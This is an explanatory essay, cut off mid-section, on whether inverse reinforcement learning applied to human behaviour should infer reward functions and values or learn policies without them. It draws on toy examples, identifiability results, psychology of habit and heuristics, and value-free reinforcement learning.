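# Whether inverse reinforcement learning on humans should infer values or learn policies without them

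## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and what "value" and "policy" mean

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring, from observed behaviour, a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and IRL methods assume that the agent tries to make the total as large as possible over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as a way to teach a machine a skill from demonstrations and to work out what reward a natural system is optimising.

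*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early application in which engineers recorded an expert helicopter pilot, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features, and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to train a 360-million-parameter model of how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

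Neither success shows what the inferred number represents. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the goal is only to imitate a demonstrator, the inferred preferences don't have to match the demonstrator's own, as long as they help with the imitation. They do have to be right if the goal is to learn what a person wants, and the dispute over IRL on humans is about this more demanding use.

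### One decision in a kitchen

Nora comes home hungry to an empty fridge and either makes toast or cooks a stew. In reinforcement learning, "hungry, at home, fridge empty" is a state, and making toast and cooking stew are the actions available to her. Suppose toast brings a reward of 2 tonight and stew a reward of 1, because the work of cooking offsets most of the pleasure. Tomorrow she will have no choice to make, and will eat leftovers for a reward of 4 if she cooked tonight, or toast again for a reward of 2 if she did not.

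To add up rewards that arrive at different times, the standard framework, the Markov decision process, multiplies later ones by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Take 0.9 per day. The action value of an action, usually written Q(s, a), is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s:

Q(toast) = 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8

Q(stew) = 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

Toast has the higher reward tonight, but stew has the higher action value because action value also counts later rewards. An observer who considered only tonight's reward would misread Nora's choice every evening she cooks.

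A policy maps situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. "When the fridge is empty, cook" is a policy, and so is "when the fridge is empty, cook seven times in ten". Neither rule includes a reward, so a system can learn Nora's policy without inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning does this by training the system to copy her observed actions. It is ordinary supervised learning, with situations as inputs and actions as labels, and Rawat and Rust note that it works without assuming the actions were good.

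Behaviour cloning is an engineer's decision about what to learn, and it leaves open how Nora chooses. Calling Nora's own policy value-free is a claim that she selects her action without consulting any stored or computed value of the options. An engineer can clone the behaviour of someone who calculates the value of every option, or fit a reward function to someone who calculates no values.

### From choice frequencies to differences in value

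The observer sees none of the numbers above, only evenings with toast and evenings with stew. To work backwards he needs an assumption about how a reward function turns into behaviour, biases included. That assumed process is the planner; Skalse and Abate call it the behavioural model. The simplest planner always takes the action with the highest action value, and a single evening of toast would refute it. Most work therefore assumes Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in value:

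P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The parameter β sets how reliably Nora chooses the option with the higher action value. At β = 0 she is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she cooks approaches 1. At β = 1, the gap of 0.8 between her two action values means she cooks on about 69 evenings in 100.

The inference runs the same calculation in reverse. With two options, dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

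log [P(stew) / P(toast)] = β × [Q(stew) − Q(toast)]

An observer who counts 69 stews and 31 toasts computes log(69/31), which is 0.8, and if he assumes β = 1 he concludes that stew is worth 0.8 more to her than toast. He can't infer the levels of the action values, since 100.8 and 100 would produce the same choices. The difference he infers also depends on the β he assumes. With β = 2, the same count would give a difference of 0.4. In practice people rarely estimate β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the usual practice of treating it as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and a reward function is fitted to their choices. Boltzmann rationality is also the standard model of the human in that field.

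The exponential in the Boltzmann rule can be derived in several ways, which rest on different assumptions about the person. One derivation starts from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the probability of picking an option is its share of the total desirability on offer. *LESS is More* (2020) shows that the Boltzmann rule follows if desirability is an exponential function of reward. The axiom also requires that adding an option leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. If a takeaway menu arrives, the odds of stew against toast must stay the same, even if the new option changes how the old ones look.

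*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts instead from a person who settles for an expected reward some margin below the best possible. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The Boltzmann pattern has the maximum entropy among them, meaning it requires the fewest further assumptions, and its β is lower when the margin is wider.

Economists reach the same formula by a third route. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, Nora takes the best option every evening, but her reward includes a passing component that she knows and the observer does not, such as a headache, a craving or a late train. If these shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, her choices look to the observer exactly as if she were Boltzmann-rational. The 31 evenings of toast therefore include lapses on the satisficing account but none on the economists' account. The observer cannot tell from the frequencies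 which account is right, yet an assistant that nudged Nora towards stew on a toast evening would be helping her on the first account and overriding her on the second.

None of these derivations is evidence that people behave this way. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, as in framing effects and loss aversion, whereas the Boltzmann rule treats these departures as noise around a correct valuation. A model is misspecified when its assumed planner differs from the process that produced the behaviour, and Skalse and Abate think no one will ever realistically remove all misspecification.

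### Many rewards, one behaviour

If we accept the observer's planner and β, he knows the difference between Nora's action values, but more than one set of rewards could have produced it. For example, if Nora enjoys cooking, it might be worth 2.8 tonight, with leftovers and toast each worth 2. Her action values would still be 2.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.6 for stew and 3.8 for toast, and she would still cook on 69 evenings in 100. But she would be cooking because she likes it, whereas under the original rewards she puts up with cooking for the sake of tomorrow's dinner.

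Such pairs are easy to construct. Given any function h that assigns a number to each state, one can add the discounted h of the next state to the reward for an action and subtract the h of the present state. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour stays exactly the same under every such change, which is called potential-based shaping. The two rewards lead to different behaviour only when the environment changes. If the fridge breaks and leftovers spoil, the Nora who cooked for tomorrow drops to about 27 stews in 100, while the Nora who likes cooking stays at 69.

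A longer record of the same kitchen would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. With ten states and three actions, a policy contains twenty independent numbers and a reward function contains thirty, so the policy provides too few equations to determine the reward. Economists often supply the missing ten by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption far from innocuous, because if it is wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly but the estimated rewards will be wrong. Observing behaviour in a changed environment is a better remedy, where possible. Cao and his colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a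 constant, provided the planner is right.

Two degenerate solutions show how little a good fit can mean. If the observer assumes only that Nora acts optimally, a reward function that is zero everywhere explains whatever she does, because it makes every action equally good. Arora and Doshi trace this observation to Ng and Russell. Boltzmann rationality rules out the zero reward, because it predicts that Nora would then choose stew and toast with equal probability. But it allows another solution, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. That gives −0.37 for stew and −1.17 for toast, with no reward for tomorrow. The difference is 0.8 and the fit is perfect. The same method would fit anyone's behaviour perfectly, whatever their reasons for it. The result is the barest kind of as-if reward, a reward function that reproduces behaviour with no claim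 that the person represents or pursues it. Economists have long worked with less empty as-if models.

### Four things called value

Much of the disagreement over IRL on humans comes from using the word "value" in four senses. One is reward, the number attached to a single event, such as the 4 for an evening of leftovers. Another is the expected sum of future reward, which is what reinforcement learning calls value. The action values of 4.6 and 3.8 are of this kind. Nora's stew has low reward but high value in this sense.

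Economic value is the worth of a single good on one scale shared by all goods, and it is supposed to be computed before choosing. Nora's stew has a place on that scale relative to a cinema ticket or an hour of sleep, whether or not anyone ever offers her the choice. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain computes such a number by default. They distinguish it from the expected sum of rewards, and they accept that reinforcement learning has to put different rewards into a common unit to add them. Economic value has further requirements, including transitivity, which means that if Nora prefers stew to toast and toast to soup, she must prefer stew to soup. A person following a rule of thumb can consistently violate transitivity, in which case no consistent scale underlies her choices.

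The last sense of "value" is what a person holds to be worthwhile. Nora may think that she ought to eat properly, or that wasting food is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe values in this sense as "thick" evaluative concepts, such as health, beauty or honesty, which both describe a thing and judge it, and so give reasons for choosing it. The number 4 doesn't show whether Nora finds leftovers delicious, thrifty or merely quick, though her reason would affect what she did if the price of meat went up.

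IRL infers reward through differences in expected sums, and its users often read the result as a statement of what the person holds worthwhile. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this confusion throughout the field, where "reward" can mean intrinsic desirability, a biological learning signal or a goal. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly propose to learn a reward function that captures the user's intentions from the user's feedback, and they list as an assumption that machines can learn intentions accurately enough. They are right to call this an assumption, because going from behaviour to reward requires a correct planner and some way of choosing among the rewards that fit. Going from reward to what Nora holds worthwhile also requires that she would stand by whatever her behaviour happens to maximise.

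*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap between behavior and preferences with an imagined "smart" pantry, which observes what its owner eats and is supposed to learn the owner's preferences and stock the kitchen accordingly. Existing recommender systems have the same gap, since they predict clicks while their designers hope to identify preferences. People can click mindlessly, as *The Inversion Problem* notes, and they can also eat mindlessly.

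### Habit and goal-directed choice

Psychologists would describe acting "mindlessly" more exactly as acting from habit. A habit is a response triggered by a cue and strengthened by repetition, and it persists when its outcome is no longer wanted. A goal-directed choice depends on the expected outcome and on how much the person wants that outcome now. Nora is cooking from habit if seeing the empty fridge makes her reach for the saucepan, and making a goal-directed choice if she cooks because she expects leftovers and wants some. The observer may count 69 stews in 100 in either case.

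Outcome devaluation tests whether an action is goal-directed or habitual. Experimenters train an animal or a person to act for some outcome, then make that outcome less desirable. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, for instance, mice filled up before the test on the flavour they had been earning. If the action drops off, it counts as goal-directed, and if it persists, it counts as a habit. The test depends on the devaluation having worked. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) found that people who kept responding were often those for whom the devaluation had been less effective, so some apparent habits may have been choices of something they still wanted.

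The ordinary record of Nora's evenings includes no devaluation, so an observer who has only that record can attribute her stews either to a reward for stew or to a habit triggered by the saucepan. A theorem of Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann implies that he can't settle which is right by preferring the simplest joint account of planner and reward.

A system that learns from human behaviour could infer the person's values or learn the policy without them. Those who favour inferring values argue that behaviour is evidence of what people want, and that an algorithm with a good enough planner can infer those wants from it. Those who favour learning the policy reply that much of human choice may involve no computed value, in which case there are no values to recover and a system does better to model what people do. A third group would model habit and goal together, using a planner with a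 cue-driven part and an outcome-driven part, and estimate how much each part contributes to each choice. Others would look for values in reflection and speech, where people give reasons that their actions don't reveal.

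## The case for inferring the values behind behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, gives two reasons for inferring a reward function instead of just copying the behaviour. The first is scientific. If animals and people learn roughly as reinforcement learning programs do, a model of them is incomplete without the reward, which nobody can look up for a living creature. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention foraging bees and singing birds as examples. A biologist might assume that a bee maximises nectar, but it may also weigh nectar against flight distance or danger, and the biologist can only infer how it does so from its behaviour.

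A second, practical reason to infer values is that engineers can often demonstrate a task that they cannot specify. Rawat and Rust cite the complaint that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on which reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Ng and Russell accepted that a robot could learn the policy directly from demonstrations, but they thought a reward function often described the same behaviour much more succinctly.

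A reward function can describe a driver's behaviour more compactly than a policy can. In a town with 1,000 junctions, a policy needs an entry for every pairing of junction and destination, about a million in all. A reward function might need only five weights, for time, distance, tolls and so on, from which a planner can work out every turn. Rawat and Rust report that a model of this kind, fitted to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of held-out routes. But rewards are not always compact, as the size of the Google Maps model shows, and the McGill slides list the succinctness of reward as an assumption of IRL.

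### Doing better than the demonstrator

Nora cooks stew on 69 evenings in 100 and makes toast on the other 31, so a perfect copy of her policy does the same. If the toast evenings are lapses, a kitchen robot that has inferred that stew is worth 0.8 more to her than toast can cook stew every evening, which gains her about 0.25 per evening on average. The copied policy provides no basis for this change, because it only specifies how often she makes each dish.

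Chess programs had the advantage of a reward set by the rules of the game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They became stronger than any human by playing against themselves. A program trained only to predict masters' moves would have learned their mistakes along with their skill.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent and tolls paid, and matches the expert's total for each feature. Two drivers with the same totals get the same reward whatever the weights are, so a system can equal the expert without inferring what the expert wants. Copying stops being enough when the system has to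 improve on the expert, because it must then change the totals, and whether a route with fewer minutes and more tolls is better depends on the weights.

An assistant may also need to learn the reward for its own sake, a task that Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call preference elicitation. Economists often need to learn people's preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with so little variation that past behaviour could not show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danes' preferences over cars and then simulated other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. A policy learned from past purchases does not measure who is better off. The Danish results are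 still simulations, and they depend on the inferred preferences staying the same when circumstances change.

Inferring values also gives researchers an explicit objective they can inspect. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) object that one cannot explain imitated behaviour in terms of ethical principles. They give each moral value its own component of the reward and represent a person's value system as the weights on those components. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's.

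An inferred reward doesn't automatically have this transparency. *Culturally-attuned AI* applies IRL to a cooking game to learn altruistic values. Its reward function is a neural network that takes inputs such as the player's distance from the stove and whether there is an onion on the bridge, and outputs a single number. No part of the network is labelled "altruism", so a researcher has to supply that interpretation.

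### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and colleagues make the most general argument for inferring values. They call a task an inversion problem when its goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not directly measure. They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander cannot see out and knows only how long sound pulses take to return. To convert those times into distances, the commander needs physics to work out the speed of sound in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. More pulses would not help without the physics. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that behavioural data are similar, except that people think they can read behaviour directly. More data improve the prediction of behaviour, but to recover mental states, an algorithm also needs a theory of how they produce behaviour.

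Their smart pantry shows what happens without such a theory. Its maker wants owners to enjoy it in the long run, so that they buy another or recommend it to friends. In many ways it succeeds. It always reorders milk in time, and it orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But this owner eats any Doritos put in front of him, and he used to limit this by buying only a few small bags. Because he eats them, the pantry replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more of those. It predicts accurately what he will eat, but he ends up eating far more than he wants to and would be nearly as willing to pay for the pantry's removal as to keep it for free.

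Adding IRL alone would not fix the pantry. An IRL algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner would infer from the empty bags that Doritos have a high reward. It needs a planner that includes the owner's trouble with self-control. Suppose a large bag brings him 3 units of pleasure when he eats it and 4 units of displeasure later, when his clothes no longer fit. At the shop, both lie in the future and the displeasure is larger, so he leaves the bag on the shelf. At home, the pleasure is immediate. In the economic model of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, people apply an extra discount to everything that is not immediate. If that discount halves the later displeasure, the bag is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to him at that moment, and he eats it.

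An observer who only sees the owner eat from the bag, and assumes that he weighs the future consistently, will conclude that he is glad to have it. If the observer has also seen him shop and allows for present bias, they can infer that he would rather not have the bag in the house. Kleinberg and colleagues cite quasi-hyperbolic discounting as an example of the formal psychology that inversion needs, and say that behavioural economics has formalised only a tiny share of what psychologists know.

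Software that learns from experts has the same problem. Radiologists may make as many as 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and Kleinberg and colleagues know of no algorithm for automating medical judgement that corrects for fatigue. Developers typically don't even record how long the radiologist had been working. In baseball, the rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone umpires actually call is an irregular oval, shorter and wider, and a robot umpire trained on their calls would learn that oval.

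Kleinberg and colleagues suggest taking account of how automatic a behaviour is when inferring preferences. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it through or commenting on it. When clicks and comments suggest different preferences, clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want. A company could also survey a small sample of users about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and use this to infer what similar users want. Evidence for the problem includes audits of Facebook, which found that the feed's ranking differed from what users said they wanted to see.

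The last step of the method is speculative. Researchers can measure how a bias shrinks as behaviour becomes less automatic, but if none of the recorded behaviour is fully deliberate, they have to extrapolate from those measurements. They must rely on psychological theory to judge whether the bias shrinks more slowly or more quickly beyond the data, and that theory mostly predicts the direction of an effect, not its size. In 2023 Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no formal technique that combined psychology and machine learning to solve inversion problems.

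### People as observers of other people

People seem able to infer some of each other's values from behaviour without formal techniques. Someone who hates chilli and sees a chilli-loving friend order the same curry every week learns to avoid that curry, whereas merely copying the friend would lead them to order it. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, scanned 43 people to find out whether they reason this way.

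Each participant ranked ten foods, then learned the tastes of two other players, one with similar preferences and one with very different ones. The participant then watched each player choose between three slot machines, which paid out the same three foods with different probabilities. Participants watched 100 choices and made 50 of their own, without ever seeing which food came out. At the end, the experimenters picked one of each participant's choices at random and gave them the food it produced to eat, so they had a reason to choose well.

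Collette and colleagues compared several models of what the participants were doing. An imitation model raises a machine's score whenever the other player picks it. This fails when the player's tastes are opposite to the participant's, so the researchers let the model flip its scores. The IRL model uses the player's known tastes to infer which foods each machine tends to give, and then applies the participant's own tastes. The researchers also tested an imitation model that learned from the machines the player rejected as well, and a model that learned only how the player ranked the machines.

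The IRL model explained participants' choices better than any rival, and it beat imitation for almost every individual. Choices of the middle-ranked machine distinguished the models best. Reversing a ranking of three foods leaves the second in place, but a person may like that food almost as much as their first choice or hardly more than their third. Participants varied widely in how often they chose the middle machine, and the IRL model followed that variation more closely. Some of this advantage may have come from the model's flexibility. Collette and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that its free parameters, which nominally govern how beliefs change, can also capture a participant's own tastes.

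The brain scans support the same conclusion. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other minds, rose with the value of a choice to the player who made it, even when that player's tastes were the opposite of the participant's. The researchers found no region that tracked how much the participant would have valued the choices they watched. Participants with a stronger signal for the dissimilar player also tended to choose better for themselves, with a correlation of 0.39.

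So people interpret others' choices through values, at least in this task. But the participants already knew the players' preferences and had to infer what the machines contained. An assistant watching Nora usually faces the reverse problem, since it knows what is in the kitchen and has to infer what she wants.

The study also can't show that the people we observe choose by value, because the players were programs. They scored the foods from 1 to 3, kept a running value for each machine, and chose by the Boltzmann rule. The participants believed they were watching real people on video and assumed that the players were pursuing valued outcomes, which the programs were designed to do. No player acted from habit, so the experiment didn't test whether observers would notice the difference between habit and choosing by value.

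### A critic as the place where preferences sit

Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward to train the actor. Some alignment researchers propose that the brain has a similar division, and that human preferences are largely its critic's learned estimates. The critic starts from a few innate rewards, such as food, and learns to value whatever predicts them. Eventually this could include money, approval and even an abstraction such as freedom. The direct evidence comes mostly from animals in simple tasks, so applying the idea to freedom is an extrapolation.

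If the proposal is right, "value" in the sense of expected future reward physically exists in a person, so researchers have something definite to infer. The proposal can also account for habits, because even if a habitual action bypasses the critic when it occurs, the critic's past estimates trained the habit. Engineers who built an AI with the same design could read or adjust its values directly in the critic, instead of rewarding its behaviour and guessing at the result.

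Heroin would excite almost anyone's reward system, yet most people who have never tried it don't want to. Opponents of the proposal conclude that the critic alone lacks some of the information about what a person values, because the aversion is in the actor, which a lifetime of experience has shaped. Defenders reply that a person who thinks ahead imagines addiction and withdrawal as well as the high, and that the critic assigns a low value to the whole prospect.

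The defenders' reply is plausible, but it makes the critic's estimate depend on which consequences come to mind. A researcher would therefore need to know both the critic and the person's picture of the world. IRL is also difficult because it works from behaviour, which the actor produces. If Nora's critic gave stew a high value ten years ago but no longer does, her habit may still lead to stew 69 times in 100.

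### Whether there is a value to find

The main objection to this position is that it assumes the existence of the values it sets out to discover. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define their problem for agents "whose behaviour is primarily guided by values". They also acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast intuitions drive most moral judgement, and accept that their model is a simplification. The rule book establishes that there is a right answer behind the umpire's calls, but the pantry's owner has no rule book. If he shops by one process and snacks by another, with no common valuation behind them, an IRL algorithm will still return a reward function, because that is the only kind of output it can produce.

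Kleinberg and colleagues have a good reply, which uses a weaker definition of preferences. By "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they doubt that anyone could measure "true" preferences or even say what those are. Their definition requires only that some of a person's choices are better evidence than others of what they would choose on reflection, and doesn't require a number stored in the person's head.

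The inversion also doesn't have to be perfect. People click on the top search results partly because they stop looking early, a tendency researchers measured by tracking eye movements. Search engineers who corrected for it produced better rankings, even though they knew little else about what searchers were thinking. Where the evidence doesn't settle what someone wants, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the algorithm keep several explanations open. A pantry built this way would restock fruit freely but Doritos cautiously. Ramachandran and Amir's method formalises this caution by returning a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer, though its accuracy still depends on the planner the method assumes.

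The owner's regret is the best evidence for inferring values. A system that doesn't infer values could predict that he will finish the bag and even that he will complain afterwards, but it would have no reason to respond to the complaint by ordering smaller bags. The reply is weaker where people express no regret and no outside standard exists. In those cases, the claim that someone would choose differently on reflection depends on a theory of reflection, and the person may have no settled answer until asked.

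## The case for learning the policy and positing no values

Hayden and Niv think people ordinarily have no settled answer about what a good is worth to them until they are asked. If they are right that the brain assigns values to goods only when it has to, the value an IRL algorithm infers for an orange often corresponds to nothing in the person.

Hayden and Niv start from the economist Milton Friedman, who in 1953 compared people making choices to an expert billiards player. The player makes his shots as if he had mastered Euclidean geometry, though he may know none. Most economists stop there and take no position on what happens in the head. Neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes economic choices, generally went further and looked for the equivalent of that geometry in neurons. Hayden and Niv think they assumed too much, because a brain could produce the same choices in other ways.

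### Choosing without valuing

Working out what things are worth is hard, and people can often avoid it. A very thirsty person takes an orange over a car, and someone who has to cross town takes the car, without working out the value of either. When two options are close, a person can pick at random or repeat an earlier choice. People sometimes labour over small differences, but not in a way that suggests they compare options in a common currency. Hayden and Niv mention shoppers who spend so long comparing brands of tinned tuna that the time, at their own wages, is worth far more than the money they save.

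Psychologists have described many heuristics that select an option without assigning a value to any of them. The priority heuristic compares the options on one attribute where they differ, stops if that settles the choice, and otherwise moves to the next attribute. This rule reproduces several well-known anomalies in how people choose between gambles. There is also some direct evidence that people work this way. In laboratory studies where participants choose which facts to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before turning to the next. Someone computing a total for each option would more naturally finish one option first.

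Suppose Nora is looking for a flat. If two flats differ in rent by more than £75 a month, she takes the cheaper one, and otherwise she takes the larger. Flat A costs £900 and has 50 square metres, flat B costs £950 and has 60, and flat C costs £1,000 and has 70. She takes B over A and C over B, because the rents are close, but A over C, because A is £100 cheaper. No set of values, one per flat, can reproduce these choices, since A would have to be worth less than B, B less than C, and C less than A. If an observer sees each comparison equally often and fits a Boltzmann-rational model, the best fit gives all three flats the same value. The model then predicts that Nora is equally likely to choose either flat in any pair, although she makes the same choice every time.

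The observer could restore the fit by letting the value of a flat depend on which other flat is on offer. Hayden and Niv think such changes risk being circular. If an option's value can shift with whatever the person has just seen or chosen, it can fit any behaviour and explains no more than a list of those events would.

A choice process can also contain quantities that correlate with value but are not themselves values. When a bee swarm needs a new home, it sends out scouts. Possible sites differ on roughly 20 dimensions, such as size and exposure to wind, but each scout samples only three or four and estimates those badly. Scouts that like a site recruit others, and the groups compete for followers until one site wins. An observer could fit a value to every site from the swarm's choices, even though no bee has calculated that value and most of the decision comes from the recruiting.

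### Preferences that depend on the question

People often give different answers when asked about their preferences in different ways, though the answers should match if people read their choices off a stored scale. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct a preference when someone elicits it, using the options in front of them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that asking someone to choose between pairs of items would be very unlikely to give the same order as asking them to rank the whole set, partly because people favour the first and last items in a list.

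Experimenters can also change what people prefer, without changing what the goods are worth, by directing their attention to an item or inducing them to choose it. Hayden and Niv add that consistent choices would not prove that a stored value exists, because a process that constructs each choice afresh may keep producing the same one.

This evidence is not decisive, because a person could have a stable value for each item and still answer inconsistently if each method of asking added its own bias. Kleinberg and colleagues would treat such biases as part of the planner and try to correct for them. But correcting an answer requires knowing which way it is biased, and if people construct their preferences, two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

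### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Heuristics explain how someone might choose between flats, but much behaviour is learned from repeated reward. Hayden and Niv argue that many reinforcement learning algorithms do this kind of learning without estimating what each action is worth. In an actor-critic system, for example, the critic can estimate only the reward to expect from a situation as a whole. The actor then becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse.

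Their example has four actions, which pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that begins by choosing at random comes to expect the average, 2.25 drops. The first action then pays 1.25 drops less than expected, so the animal chooses it less often, while the third and fourth each pay 0.75 more than expected, so it chooses them more often. As it favours the better actions, its expectation rises towards 3, the gap between expected and actual reward shrinks to zero, and learning stops.

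Nothing in this process keeps the weights of the third and fourth levers equal. If the third gets ahead by luck, the animal presses it more often, which strengthens it further. The actor's weights may end at 0, 0, 1 and 0, or just as easily at 0, 0, 0 and 1, since both policies collect as much juice as possible. In either case the weights no longer contain any information about how good the other levers are. Even halfway through learning, they might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, which bears little relation to 1, 2, 3 and 3. The critic doesn't contain this information either, because it has a single number for the whole situation.

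Hayden and Niv's example shows how IRL could go wrong, though they don't discuss IRL. Suppose an observer sees 100 presses, all on the third lever, and assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The formula would make the third lever infinitely better than the others, so he adds one imaginary press of each lever to keep the estimates finite. The third lever now appears to be worth log(101/1), or about 4.6, more than every other lever. He concludes that the animal greatly prefers the third lever to the fourth, which gives the same reward, and that it doesn't care whether it gets the fourth or the first. A longer record makes the error worse, and after 1,000 such presses the inferred gap between the third and fourth levers is 6.9.

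If the third lever breaks, an assistant guided by this reward function has no reason to send the animal to the fourth lever instead of the first, which would give it a third as much juice. An observer with the right planner would avoid the false conclusion but would learn only that no lever gives more juice than the third. Behaviour cloning wouldn't show which lever to use next either, but it has the advantage that a copied policy includes no claim about what the animal thinks of the other levers.

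Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose policy learning as a minimal model of operant behaviour, which is behaviour shaped by its consequences. In a value-based model, a stimulus leads to an action only through hidden values, so a researcher has to postulate those values and a rule that turns them into choices. A policy model connects the stimulus to the action directly. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* provides some support from animals. In nine mice learning to collect a reward, a policy-learning model fitted better than a value-learning model with the same number of free parameters.

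### Action as the completion of a pattern

These models still contain rewards, which the policy learns to increase. Leibo and colleagues remove the rewards too. In their theory of appropriateness, a person has something like a large language model in their head and acts by continuing a pattern. The theory models the person as if they answered three questions, the last of which gives the action: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

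Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, illustrate this with Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. If there is a plate instead of the banana, she needs no reminder that plates are inedible, because her general knowledge already makes eating one an unlikely continuation. The model arrives at these continuations without assigning a numerical value to the apple.

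Leibo and colleagues argue that remembered beliefs such as "Alice likes apples", which may look like values, are themselves conclusions from past behaviour. Someone who has many memories of happily listening to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music, and few of happily listening to electronic dance music, infers that they are the kind of person who prefers the folk music. The preference results from what they did, although it can then influence what they do next. One might object that "happily" already contains an evaluation. According to the theory, people also infer their feelings partly from their situation and their racing hearts, but much about hunger and pain would still need explaining.

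An IRL algorithm that assumes a fixed reward function has no good way to represent a person's music choices shifting from rock to electronic. Leibo and colleagues say that the person simply changed their mind. An engineer could let the reward depend on the date or on listening history, but that is the same kind of repair that Hayden and Niv distrust. A single reward may also fail to combine a person's different roles. A group that forbids alcohol has no ranking of Scotch whiskies, while a whisky club may encourage smoky ones. Someone who belongs to both may follow each group's standards in a different setting, and a reward function averaged over the two settings would not describe their behavior in either.

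Skilled behaviour can look like optimisation even when the person doesn't understand all the trade-offs involved. The sequel describes a study of bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Their bows provide most of the meat they eat, yet expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in the design. Most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". An IRL algorithm might infer sensible weights on power and durability from the finished bows, but those weights could describe what generations of makers had found to work rather than anything the present maker was weighing up.

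Leibo and colleagues think their theory and reward-based theories are both general enough to accommodate all the facts about human behaviour, but argue that theirs is simpler because nobody has to specify a reward function. To show that it can match its rival, they imagine telling the network that the goal of a game is to maximise some quantity, then asking what the player does next. A powerful enough network would name the maximising move. This argument proves less than they need. It assumes a lot by starting with a network that already contains a culture's common sense, and a theory that can imitate any maximiser rules out as little behaviour as the theory it is meant to replace.

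### People as short programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a proposal that is easier to test. An observer can predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing by knowing the script, "wait for the green light, then walk," without knowing where the pedestrian is going or what they believe. The paper's system, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), tries to write such scripts as computer code.

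ROTE gives a language model the record of what someone saw and did, and the model writes about 30 short Python programs that might have produced it. The system then weights the programs by Bayes' rule:

P(program | record) ∝ P(program) × P(record | program)

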